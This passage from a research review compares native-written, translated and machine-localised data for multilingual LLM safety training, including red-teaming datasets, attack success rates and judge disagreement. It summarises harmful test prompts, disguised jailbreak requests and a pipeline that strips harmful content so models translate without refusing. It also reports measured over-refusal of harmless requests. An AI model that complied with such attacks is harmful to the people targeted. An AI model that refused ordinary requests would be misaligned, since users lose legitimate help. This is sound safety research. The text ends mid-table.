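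Translation quality dropped after DPO. The score for overlap with a reference translation fell from 32.3 to 25.7 when translating from English and from 37.8 to 29.5 when translating into English. These drops are hard to reconcile with the abstract of *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, which describes the loss in general performance as minimal. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute them to the lack of translation examples in the training data. They did not test for over-refusal, so some of the safety improvement may have come from declining harmless requests.

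### Differences between languages

GPT-4 rated fewer answers as harmful in all six languages after training, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. The table shows the results of DPO after SFT on the translated prompts.

| Language | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2% | 11.6% | 69% |
| Russian | 28.5% | 12.0% | 58% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 12.6% | 58% |
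| Spanish | 33.5% | 15.1% | 55% |
| Hindi | 26.9% | 15.5% | 43% |
| French | 31.8% | 18.4% | 42% |

The reductions on prompts written by native speakers of each language were 79.0% in Arabic, 72.4% in Hindi and 32.1% in French. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that their methods may be especially good for languages underrepresented in the base model's training. The results on the translated test give little support for this, since English improved the most and Hindi the second least.

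The Hindi results are therefore good on the native-written test but disappointing on the English prompts translated into Hindi. One possible reason is that the native-written test is close to the training data. The researchers kept the test prompts separate from the seeds, but both came from the same collection, written to the same instructions and categories. Translation errors could also have lowered the result on the translated prompts. Prompts from writers who had no part in the training set would make a better test.

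The first version of the paper reports an unusual result for French. The overall rate of harmful answers to French prompts written by native speakers fell, but the rate for local harm rose. Aakanksha and colleagues had no explanation and called for more research. They left the remark about French out of the version they later published at a conference.

A chart in the conference version compares training on examples of global harm only with training on examples of both global and local harm. In French, harmful answers to local prompts fell by 6% with global examples only and by 45% with both. In Arabic, they fell by 77% and 79%. Adding local examples seems to have helped a great deal in French but very little in Arabic.

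The 45% reduction in French conflicts with the reported rise, so the two results must come from different training runs. The chart has no label for training method or mixture, but its averages for combined training are well above those for the 15% mixture, so it may show the run on safety data alone. Either way, the local French result seems to depend on the details of training, and a team should not conclude from it that safety data makes local harm worse.

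### Training on local harm alone

The table compares three safety sets, one with only global examples, one with only local examples and one with both. It shows the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as harmful. All the test prompts are native-written.

| Test prompts and method | Global only | Local only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local prompts, SFT | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Local prompts, DPO after SFT | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
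| Global prompts, SFT | 12.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Global prompts, DPO after SFT | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Training on global examples alone cut the rate of harmful answers to local prompts by more than half, from about 26%. This transfer is less surprising because many of the "local" prompts can be recognized as harmful without local knowledge. One Hindi example asks how to threaten Dalits, a group that faces caste discrimination, into leaving a school. Someone who has never heard of Dalits can still see that this is a request for help with a threat. The "local" label also covers harms that only an insider would notice, and the experiment does not separate the two kinds.

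With DPO, local examples alone gave the best results, even on global prompts, which is harder to explain. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the model learns something common to both kinds of harm. That could explain why local examples help on global prompts, but not why adding global examples made the results worse.

Perhaps the model learns more from local prompts because they are harder. A model that learns to decline indirect requests may also decline blatant ones. Easy global examples would also carry little weight in DPO if the model already ranked their responses correctly, so training on them might have mostly wasted time.

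The local-only model may also have become more cautious about everything. Some local prompts look innocent, like the Persian mother's question, and a model that learns to refuse them may start to refuse ordinary questions about children. Greater caution would lower the harmful rate on both tests, but only an over-refusal test could show whether it happened.

The three runs may also have used different numbers of safety examples. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the differences in results, but they do not report how many examples the global-only and local-only sets contain. The test has well over a thousand local prompts and over three thousand global ones, so a lucky selection of prompts is unlikely to explain gaps of 3.0 and 4.9 points. However, each version of the model appears to have been trained only once, and a second run could have given different results.

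No study appears to have directly repeated the local-only result. *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024) also divided its preference questions into global (1,138) and local (17,439) but combined them for training. Neuwinger and colleagues likewise trained on translated and localised prompts together.

The closest later tests are of guard models. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard model for Indian languages, scored 0.028 higher on prompts and 0.060 higher on answers with generic, culturally adapted and jailbreak data combined than with culturally adapted data alone. This suggests the opposite of the Aya result, although the extra jailbreak examples may explain some of the difference.

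*FanarGuard* (2025), a filter for Arabic, casts some doubt on how far general safety data covers local harm. One version trained without culturally sensitive examples had an average error of 1.39 points when rating cultural safety, while the versions trained with such examples had average errors below 1 point. A model may need local examples to recognise local harms, even if general training makes it refuse many requests involving such harms.

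A team should not drop global examples based on one unrepeated result. But English datasets already contain plenty of them, so it makes more sense to take most of the global examples from there and ask native speakers for local prompts. The team can then train with and without the global examples and check over-refusal both times.

### GPT-4 and native speakers disagree about harm

All the results so far depend on GPT-4's judgement. To check it, the researchers sampled 100 prompts, apparently in each language, and paid native speakers to say whether the models' answers were harmful.

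| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| DPO without the SFT stage | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

Native speakers considered 30.5% of the answers harmful after SFT and DPO, almost exactly the rate GPT-4 gave the base model before that training. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would estimate half the harm rate that native speakers found.

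GPT-4 and native speakers agreed more closely on the relative improvement than on the absolute rates of harm. According to GPT-4, DPO after SFT reduced harmful answers by (30.8 − 14.4) / 30.8, or 53%. According to native speakers, the reduction was (56.7 − 30.5) / 56.7, or 46%. For SFT alone, the reductions were 64% and 55%. They also ranked the four models in the same order. GPT-4 was therefore useful for choosing between training methods, even though it measured the remaining harm poorly.

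Aakanksha and colleagues describe GPT-4's agreement with native speakers as high, but the percentages make it look better than it is. Native speakers rated 69.5% of the answers safe after SFT and DPO, so a judge that called every answer safe would agree with them 69.5% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 79.7% of the time, which is only about ten points better.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the share of harmful answers GPT-4 missed, assuming the table's rates apply to the same answers. For the base model, GPT-4 and native speakers disagreed on 33.2% of answers, and the share rated harmful was 25.9 percentage points higher for native speakers. Native speakers alone therefore flagged about 29.6% of answers, and GPT-4 alone about 3.7%. By this estimate, GPT-4 missed about half of the answers that native speakers considered harmful. After SFT and DPO, the same calculation gives about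 60%.

Part of the explanation is probably that GPT-4 did not understand local harm, a possibility Aakanksha and colleagues raise. But the published comparison does not separate local from global prompts, so it cannot show whether the gap was wider for local harm. GPT-4 and the native speakers may also have answered different questions. The paper says that GPT-4 judged whether the answer was harmful, while native speakers judged "the presented prompt and completion". Every prompt was harmful by design, so some raters may have marked a pair as harmful because of the request.

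Judges of text in the same language can also disagree about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same answers to English prompts. For one set of 520 answers from Llama 3, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. Some evaluators count any answer that does not refuse as a success, while others count only text that could plausibly cause harm. Two evaluators disagreed about which of two models was safer. The native raters in the Aya project may likewise have disagreed with GPT-4 partly because they defined harm differently, and not only because they noticed things it missed.

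Local knowledge still matters for some answers. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. The sensible approach for a team collecting its own data is to give native speakers and the LLM judge the same written definition of harm, then examine their disagreements separately for local and global prompts.

The gap is more serious because GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the models trained on them. If it missed a kind of harm when choosing answers, the models could learn to produce that harm, and GPT-4 would miss it again in the test. The evidence for this is mixed. Native speakers saw a smaller improvement than GPT-4 did after SFT, which is consistent with the problem, but they saw a larger one for DPO without the SFT stage (32% compared with GPT-4's 28%).

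### The dataset as a test of newer models

Anyone can download the dataset. Microsoft's *pyrit.datasets.fetch aya redteaming dataset*, a documentation page for the testing tool PyRIT, lists the dataset's licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. PyRIT can select prompts by language, category and whether the harm is global or local.

Recent models do very well on the Aya prompts. With the benchmark's default judge, Neuwinger and colleagues found failure rates of 0.3% to 2.1% for five instruction-tuned models. But Olmo 3 7B, whose failure rate was 2.1%, gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the machine-translated requests in the team's own multilingual test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 0.8% and 15.9%. The two tests used different judges, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide to treat a low Aya failure rate as proof of safety. The Aya prompts are also mostly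 short and blunt, and developers may have trained on them, since they have been public since 2024.

A team working in one of the eight languages can still use the prompts as seeds or as examples for its writers, but it needs new prompts for the final test. A team working in Twi or Hausa has less evidence to go on, because Aya 23 already supported all six languages in the training experiments.

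## Translated and machine-written alternatives

Most teams cannot pay native speakers to write thousands of prompts, so they translate English data, have a model adapt the translations to local conditions, or have a model write prompts from scratch. Even the Aya project used a model to generate more examples from its native-written ones. These methods can produce more than a million examples at little cost, and training on them reduces harmful answers. Researchers have rarely compared them directly with native-written data, so it is hard to say what a team gives up by using them.

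### What translation loses

A translation keeps the people and institutions of the original, as with the landlord's request. In a Ukrainian example from Neuwinger and colleagues, the English prompt asks for help designing a system to track dangerous people online, supposedly for research. One Ukrainian version names political dissidents as the targets, while a localised version names Russians, using a derogatory wartime word for them. Nothing in the English prompt would lead a translator to that word, so a model whose safety tuning used only translations would not be trained on it there.

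Slang causes a different problem, because a translator may replace an insult with a neutral word or a literal translation that is no longer insulting. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a 2025 translation method that deliberately preserves toxicity. Its inventors demonstrated it on Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, which mixes in words from other languages. The review also cites evidence that some complex harms change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them.

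Machine translation sometimes removes harmful intent. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate 10,000 English preference pairs into Hausa, and report in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* that machine translation softens harmful language. Human editors corrected 3,000 of the pairs, partly by restoring the harmful intent in the worse answers.

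This softening is especially damaging in preference pairs. In a pair meant to teach refusal, the better answer declines and the worse one helps with the harmful request. If translation makes the worse answer vague and harmless, DPO still lowers its probability, but the model only learns to prefer one safe answer to another. The researchers found such pairs among the 7,000 that nobody edited. Translation may not be the only cause, since some pairs could already have contained two safe answers in English.

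Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, measured how often translations of safety prompts go wrong, checking 500 prompts each in Bengali and Malay. Plain translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. These rates fell to 12% and 3% after a model scored each translation on criteria for safety testing, including local fit and preservation of the harmful intent, and rewrote the weak ones. Some of the original errors may have been missing localisation rather than mistranslation, and newer models may do better. A team should still tell its checkers, human or machine, to mark a translation as wrong if it makes a harmful request polite.

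LinguaSafe also contains what Ning and colleagues call native data, most of it toxic text from forums and social media. They cite earlier research in which models produced much less toxic output from translated text than from naturally occurring text. But forum posts are not requests to an assistant, so this is not evidence about native-written prompts. The team used two guard models to select the harmful posts, so the collection probably lacks harms that those models do not detect.

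### Why models refuse to translate harmful text

A safety-tuned model may refuse to translate a harmful request. The best available translator can therefore fail on the examples that a safety dataset needs. If the pipeline doesn't check for refusals, it may save them in the dataset as translated prompts.

In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used two translators to get around refusals when translating English training data into Hindi for a model with 4 billion parameters. A guard model first picked out the unsafe prompts and answers, about 5% of the total. These went to Google Cloud Translation, a conventional service that typically translates such text without refusing. Llama 3.1 405B translated the rest, with instructions to leave code, formulas and web addresses unchanged.

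Using Google to translate the safety examples solved the refusal problem but produced weaker translations. A judge model consistently preferred Llama's translations to Google's. Conventional services often translate line by line, which can break the connection between sentences.

Paul and colleagues also tested whether filtering translations helps. A second model scored each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and they kept only those with full marks. They also checked whether each translated answer still fitted its prompt. Filtering cut the Llama-translated data from 200,000 to 100,000 examples for SFT, and by the same amount for DPO. The table compares the resulting models.

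| Outcome in Hindi | Filtered data | Unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 4.39 |
| Grade-school maths | 43.44% | 44.28% |
| Following instructions | 55.51% | 57.10% |
| Reasoning and conversation (1 to 10) | 4.97 | 4.51 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The filtered half of the data did about as well as the full set. Filtering produced one clear gain, in reasoning and conversation, but that test had only 40 prompts, and for the Google-translated data the unfiltered set scored higher (5.01, against 4.62 filtered).

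All five outcomes measure general ability or fluency, not harmful answers. The study is useful evidence about translating an ordinary instruction dataset, but it cannot show whether the Hindi model became safer. Later papers have not always made this clear. The Hausa study describes the Hindi work as improving safety performance with 20,000 to 60,000 examples. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues reports that 40,000 filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones in "alignment performance", which here means general ability. The smaller set did worse on maths (40.79% compared with 43.44%).

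A quality filter could also remove safety examples by accident. The NVIDIA filter scored answers partly on helpfulness, and a judge model may well rate a refusal as unhelpful. Paul and colleagues do not report how many of the unsafe examples remained. A team that uses a similar filter should count the refusals before and after filtering.

Filtering fine-tuning data can greatly affect a model's safety. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that seem harmless but weaken a model's refusals. Their filter compares the model's internal state on each example with its states on known safe and unsafe answers, then keeps the fifth of the data that looks safest. Across four models, training on that fifth led to about 61% fewer harmful answers than training on a random selection. Even a fluent translation labelled "safe" can evidently make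 a model less safe. One of the two data sources consisted entirely of examples already labelled safe, but after training on random examples from it, Llama 3 8B gave 794 harmful answers on one multilingual test, compared with 83 after filtering.

Refusals written by a model need checking too. The review describes an attempt to train open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on unfiltered refusals made attacks on the models succeed up to 16.6 percentage points more often, apparently because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous ones reduced the problem.

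### Evidence from guard models

The strongest evidence for local text comes from guard models. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a content filter for Singapore, whose developers trained the same classifier on different data and compared F1 scores. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier scored 45.3% when trained only on public English data and 80.3% when trained only on comments by Singaporeans. Adding the English data to the local comments raised the score only to 81.5%. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, the developers also found that naively translated training data lowered performance.

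The 35-point gap is large, but the two sources probably differed in topic and style as well as in who wrote them. The classifier also worked in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, even though its training data contained almost no examples written purely in those languages. The developers attribute this to the model that converted the text into numbers for the classifier. The result therefore supports collecting text from the community, but not necessarily collecting it separately in each of the community's languages.

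The review describes two other guard models, for which the evidence is less direct. SEALGuard's developers trained it on 266,000 prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages, some from local sources and some translated. It was 48% better than Meta's Llama Guard at blocking harmful prompts, but because the training data mixed both kinds of prompt, this result cannot show which kind helped.

CultureGuard, which localised names and customs before translating, used models to generate its examples. A safety classifier filtered them and native speakers then validated them. The final set had 386,000 examples in nine languages. The resulting guard model did better on non-English tests than guards trained on translated English data, and also worked in languages outside its training set. Localised synthetic data can apparently outperform plain translation even when native speakers only check it.

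Translation may be more useful for running a filter than for training one. In a 2025 study cited in the review, translating possibly offensive messages into English and then classifying them worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. This is a cheap option for a team that only needs a filter, although slang can also get lost when translating into English.

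Results for a classifier may not hold for a tuned assistant. A guard model only has to recognise harm, so it depends heavily on training data that contains the words local people use. An assistant can usually already refuse some harmful requests in English, and training may only need to extend that ability to another language. In RefusEU, training on English pairs alone achieved much of this transfer. An assistant must also answer harmless requests well, which a classifier's score does not measure.

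### How MSafeTemp turns English prompts into local ones

In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues released MSafeTemp, a far larger attempt to produce safety data for assistants without using native writers. They avoided translation refusals by removing the harmful content before translating.

The process starts with a harmful English request, such as one for a message urging students to join in bullying a classmate. The model Gemma 4 31B replaces the harmful parts with labelled slots, producing a template that asks for a message urging a [target group] to join in the [harmful activity] of a [victim]. Because the template is harmless, Gemma is much less likely to refuse to translate it. Gemma then fills the slots directly in the target language, while GPT-OSS-120B, a model from another developer, checks each stage. Each English request has three templates per language, a translation and two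 paraphrases, and each template receives up to five sets of harmful words, so one request can become 15 harmful requests in a language such as Swahili.

The same templates also produce harmless counterparts. If the slots contain "classmates", "birthday party" and "friend", the message about bullying becomes an ordinary invitation. Developers can use these counterparts to test for over-refusal and to train against it.

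To localise prompts, Gemma writes a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organisations, events and sensitive topics. A judge model accepts an entry only where it fits, which happened in 28% of the training templates. In one Swiss German example, a prompt about refusing to hire older people became one about refusing to hire asylum seekers because of "welfare tourism". The new prompt describes a different harm but keeps the harm category of the English seed. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local reference can make a prompt more severe than its label suggests.

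The cards are probably the weakest part of the process. Another model checked them, but people reviewed only the cards for a few languages the researchers knew. Zulu has no card, so it has no localised prompts. The method can include only local harms that Gemma can describe, and Gemma's coverage is likely to be thinnest for the communities with the least digital text.

The researchers expanded 2,500 English seeds into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, including 97,120 localised ones. That is roughly 740 prompts per seed, compared with about nine in the Aya project. They trained on the prompts derived from 2,000 seeds and kept those from the other 500 for testing. The 60-language test described earlier takes its 200 requests from HarmBench, an English safety benchmark. Expanding the seeds produces more prompts, but the underlying requests still come from English datasets.

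### What MSafeTemp found in current open models

The table shows the attack success rate for eight open models on both test sets. The HarmBench requests are short and direct. Most requests in the other set, drawn from the WildGuardMix collection, are disguised with a pretext such as role-play or research.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localised | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localised |
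|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
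| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The choice of test can change the conclusion about a model. Gemma looked somewhat safer in translation than in English on HarmBench, though with only 200 English requests the difference could be chance. It failed four times as often in translation as in English on the WildGuardMix prompts.

A model with a low failure rate can also refuse many harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave a harmful answer, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless twins on HarmBench and 45.1% on the WildGuardMix set. Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% and 17.0%.

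The localised columns cover fewer templates, so a fairer comparison uses the same requests for both versions. Neuwinger and colleagues made this comparison in twelve languages, changing only the words that filled the template slots. Apertus 8B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of prompts with generic words and 13.1% with local ones. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the rates were 14.0% and 13.3%. Local references made little difference to how often either model gave harmful answers.

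The local words may have changed which requests succeeded. Among the requests that succeeded with either generic or local words, fewer than half succeeded with both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local references expose failures that translation cannot reach. That may be true, but any two sets of words might produce a similar mismatch. In their data, testing only one set of words per template missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. Testing a second set of generic words would show how much of the mismatch is due to local content.

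### What training on MSafeTemp changed

The researchers trained several smaller models with SFT on refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, all written by Gemma. Ordinary instruction data supplied about three quarters of the training signal. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs of its own answers. The table shows four instruction-tuned models before and after both stages. Attack success and over-refusal are averages over the HarmBench languages, and the maths test is in English.

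| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo became much safer but refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. All four models got worse at maths, which the researchers think may be due to the quality of the general instruction data.

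DPO mainly corrected excessive caution. After SFT, the Apertus model so rarely gave harmful answers that only 5,088 of its 58,272 preference pairs came from harmful prompts. The rest taught it to prefer a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal. Olmo's over-refusal rate rose to 28.4% after SFT, and DPO reduced it only to 19.8%.

Olmo's results varied widely by language, which its average doesn't show. Over-refusal barely changed in English, from 10.3% to 10.1%, but rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. An English-only check would have missed these increases. Some of the responses counted as over-refusals may be cautious or partial answers rather than full refusals. When the researchers counted only full refusals in a sample from Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared, but the sample did not include Olmo.

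Safety also improved in languages outside the training data. In the 16 untrained languages, average attack success fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus 8B, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. The final rates are only slightly higher than those in the trained languages. However, several of the untrained languages, such as Bosnian, Galician and Luxembourgish, have close relatives in the training set. The five African languages in the test are a better guide for a team working in Twi.

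| Language | In the training data | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

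For Apertus, machine-written data in the language itself seems to have helped considerably. Attack success in the three trained languages ended below 1.5%, while Hausa and Zulu improved much less. The pattern is weaker for Llama and absent for Olmo, whose attack success in Amharic quadrupled. This may be because Olmo's Amharic was too poor before training to give usable help with anything, but that is a guess. The results vary too much for an average to be a reliable guide to any one language.

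None of these runs isolates the effect of the localised prompts, and none uses the same amount of English data. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on RefusEU, a much smaller dataset, gave harmful answers 0.0% of the time on a test in nine non-English languages, compared with 0.9% after training on MSafeTemp and 3.3% for the original model. But every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal, so the model could have scored 0.0% by refusing almost everything.

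### How native and fluent speakers rated the prompts

Neuwinger and colleagues asked volunteers with experience in AI safety or content moderation to check some of the prompts in languages they spoke natively or fluently. The volunteers returned 15 submissions in 11 languages, each covering 20 prompts labelled harmful and 20 labelled harmless. The prompts averaged 4.43 out of 5 for natural wording and 4.46 for cultural fit. The raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones.

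The averages overstate quality, partly because they include English. Raters endorsed 158 of 160 labels in English and German, but about 71% (counting skipped questions) in the other nine languages. French and Greek had the lowest ratings for natural wording, at 3.64 and 3.38. Ten of the 11 languages are European and the other is Chinese, so nobody checked the prompts in Hausa, Bengali or Amharic, where machine-written text is likely to be worse.

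Raters called 19% of the harmless twins mislabelled and were unsure about another 12%, so some of Olmo's apparent over-refusals could be sensible. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain over-refusal rates above 40% in Swahili and Estonian, unless the labels are much worse in those languages.

Before using MSafeTemp, a team should have native speakers read a sample, spending most of their time on the harmless counterparts. If a third of those labels are doubtful, supervised fine-tuning may teach the model to answer some requests it should decline.

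### The comparison that is missing

The obvious way to compare native-written and translated preference data is to train the same model separately on equal amounts of each. A brief literature search found no such experiment, although one may exist.

The Hausa study by Lemofouet and colleagues comes closest. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the 3,000 pairs that people had corrected, and separately on those pairs plus the 7,000 uncorrected translations. The larger set helped SFT on other measures and made little difference to DPO. But the two sets differ in size as well as quality, and both consist of translations.

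The study also cannot rank the datasets by safety, because the LLM judge rated every version of the model as refusing all 500 harmful test prompts, including the version with no Hausa training. That version mostly failed to engage with the Hausa, and the judge rated 96.2% of its refusals as low quality. The researchers had also removed privacy violations and white-collar crime from the data as irrelevant to the Hausa context. Hausa writers working without a list of categories might have considered these topics relevant.

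LoDNA does contain matched literal and localised prompts, but Oppong and colleagues used them to examine models rather than to train them.

One reason for the gap is that native-written and translated data are hard to match. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), a study of the neurons involved in refusals, used translations because native text would also differ from the English in meaning, context and length. Translations suit a study of how models represent different languages. But those differences are much of what native writers offer, so an experiment meant to help a team decide which data to buy should keep them.

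A small version would be affordable for a team that is already collecting prompts. The team could take 1,000 native-written prompts and 1,000 translated ones covering similar categories of harm, generate answers to both sets with the same models, and have the same native speakers choose between the answers. The test prompts should come from native speakers who wrote none of the training data, and the test should also include some translated requests and some harmless ones. Adding 1,000 localised translations would help separate the effect of local content from the effect of native authorship. Each version of the training data needs several training runs.

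A team needs to test the value of native judgements separately, by having native speakers and an LLM label the same pairs and training one model on each set of labels. Otherwise, it could credit its writers with an improvement that came from its judges.

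## How many examples are needed

Researchers have used as few as 100 preference pairs per language and as many as 1.8 million prompts to change how models handle harmful requests. These numbers are hard to compare because they count different things. "How much data" can mean the seed prompts people write, the larger set of prompts a model or translator makes from them, the pairs or example answers used in training, or the share of safety examples in the training mixture.

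A project can have many more preference pairs than native-written seeds. The 5,457 pairs in the Aya safety set apparently came from only 600 such seeds, so a team that based its writing target on the number of pairs would plan to write about nine times as much as it needed.

Other projects started from much less human writing, or from none in the target language. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added a few hundred safety examples in English. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 translated pairs per language for training. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used 25,000 examples for Singlish, and *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 English examples to build a guard model. *Who Transfers Safety?* also includes a training experiment with 802 harmful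 prompts per language.

| Study | Written by people in the target language | Harmful prompts in training | What the model learned from | Safety share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | A few hundred prompts (English) | A few hundred | Example answers | About 3% |
| Aya | 100 seeds per language | About 900 per language | 5,457 pairs | 15% in the main mixture |
| RefusEU | None | 2,889 per language | 2,889 pairs per language | 100% |
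| MSafeTemp | None | Hundreds of thousands | Example answers, then pairs | About a quarter in SFT |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | 100 per language | 700 pairs in seven languages | 100% |
| Lim and colleagues | Forum posts, placed in templates | About 12,500 | Example answers, pairs or single rated answers | 50%, or 100% with DPO |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | None | 802 per language | Translated refusals | 100% |
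| Chen and colleagues | None | 1,000 English seeds, harmful and harmless | Labels with written reasoning | Does not apply (guard model) |

The table omits NVIDIA's Hindi study because it measured general ability, not safety. Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of English examples, and Zhao and colleagues varied the number of translated pairs. No study in the table varied the number of non-English prompts written by native speakers, so any estimate of how many are needed is partly a guess.

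### The early finding in English

Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the ordinary instructions they used to fine-tune LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the mixture, made the model substantially safer and did little harm to its general ability. With too many safety examples, the model began to refuse harmless requests that looked like harmful ones.

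This result is now mainly of historical interest. LLaMA was pretrained mostly on English, so it could already process the requests and only had to learn to decline them. A model pretrained on little Swahili has to learn both skills in that language. Current models have also usually had some safety tuning, so a team working on another language is often extending refusal behaviour that already exists in English.

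### What 100 translated pairs per language can do

Zhao and colleagues first measured how strongly a model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer in each language. They call this the reward gap:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{\log p(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log p(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

The symbols are the same as in the DPO formula. Here $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is a harmful answer. The new symbol, $|y|$, is the length of an answer in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Dividing by length is necessary because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and a longer text has a lower total probability.

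In English, Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 1.58, which means a typical token of the refusal was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the harmful answer. In Bengali the gap was 0.04, so the two were almost equally probable. The table compares the gap with the attack success rate on the same 100 prompts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
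| Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Attack success rate | 9% | 15% | 22% | 50% | 57% | 55% |

Languages with a larger gap were nearly always safer. This was also true for Gemma 2 9B and, more loosely, for Qwen2.5 7B. But the gap does not work as a safety threshold across models. In Korean, Gemma had a gap of 0.44 and an attack success rate of 14%, while Qwen had a larger gap of 0.69 and a higher attack success rate of 21%.

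Part of the English advantage may also come from how the researchers made the pairs. In their training data, each refusal was the model's own English answer, which they translated into the other languages with Google Translate. The gap measurement seems to use the same pairs, since the English average is 1.58 in both. A model assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to a machine translation of it.

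The training method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), uses the English gap as a target for the other languages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \left(\beta\,\text{RG}_{t} - \text{RG}_{en}\right)^2 + \lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

$\text{RG}_t$ is the gap for a pair in the target language, and $\text{RG}_{en}$ is the gap that a frozen copy of the model gives for the English version of the same pair. The constant $\beta$ was 1 for Llama. In the second term, $h$ is the model's internal state after an English prompt and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding state in the frozen copy, so this term discourages changes to how the model handles English.

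Suppose the gap for one pair is 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The first term is then (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.34. If training raises the Swahili gap to 1, the term falls to about 0.34. DPO's loss always falls as the margin widens, though by less and less, because it has no target like the English gap.

Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts from an English dataset and translated them, with their answers, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They trained every method on the same 700 pairs. The main test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts translated by native speakers. Irrelevant answers count as successful attacks in this test, so the rates below include some answers that were useless but not harmful.

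| Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
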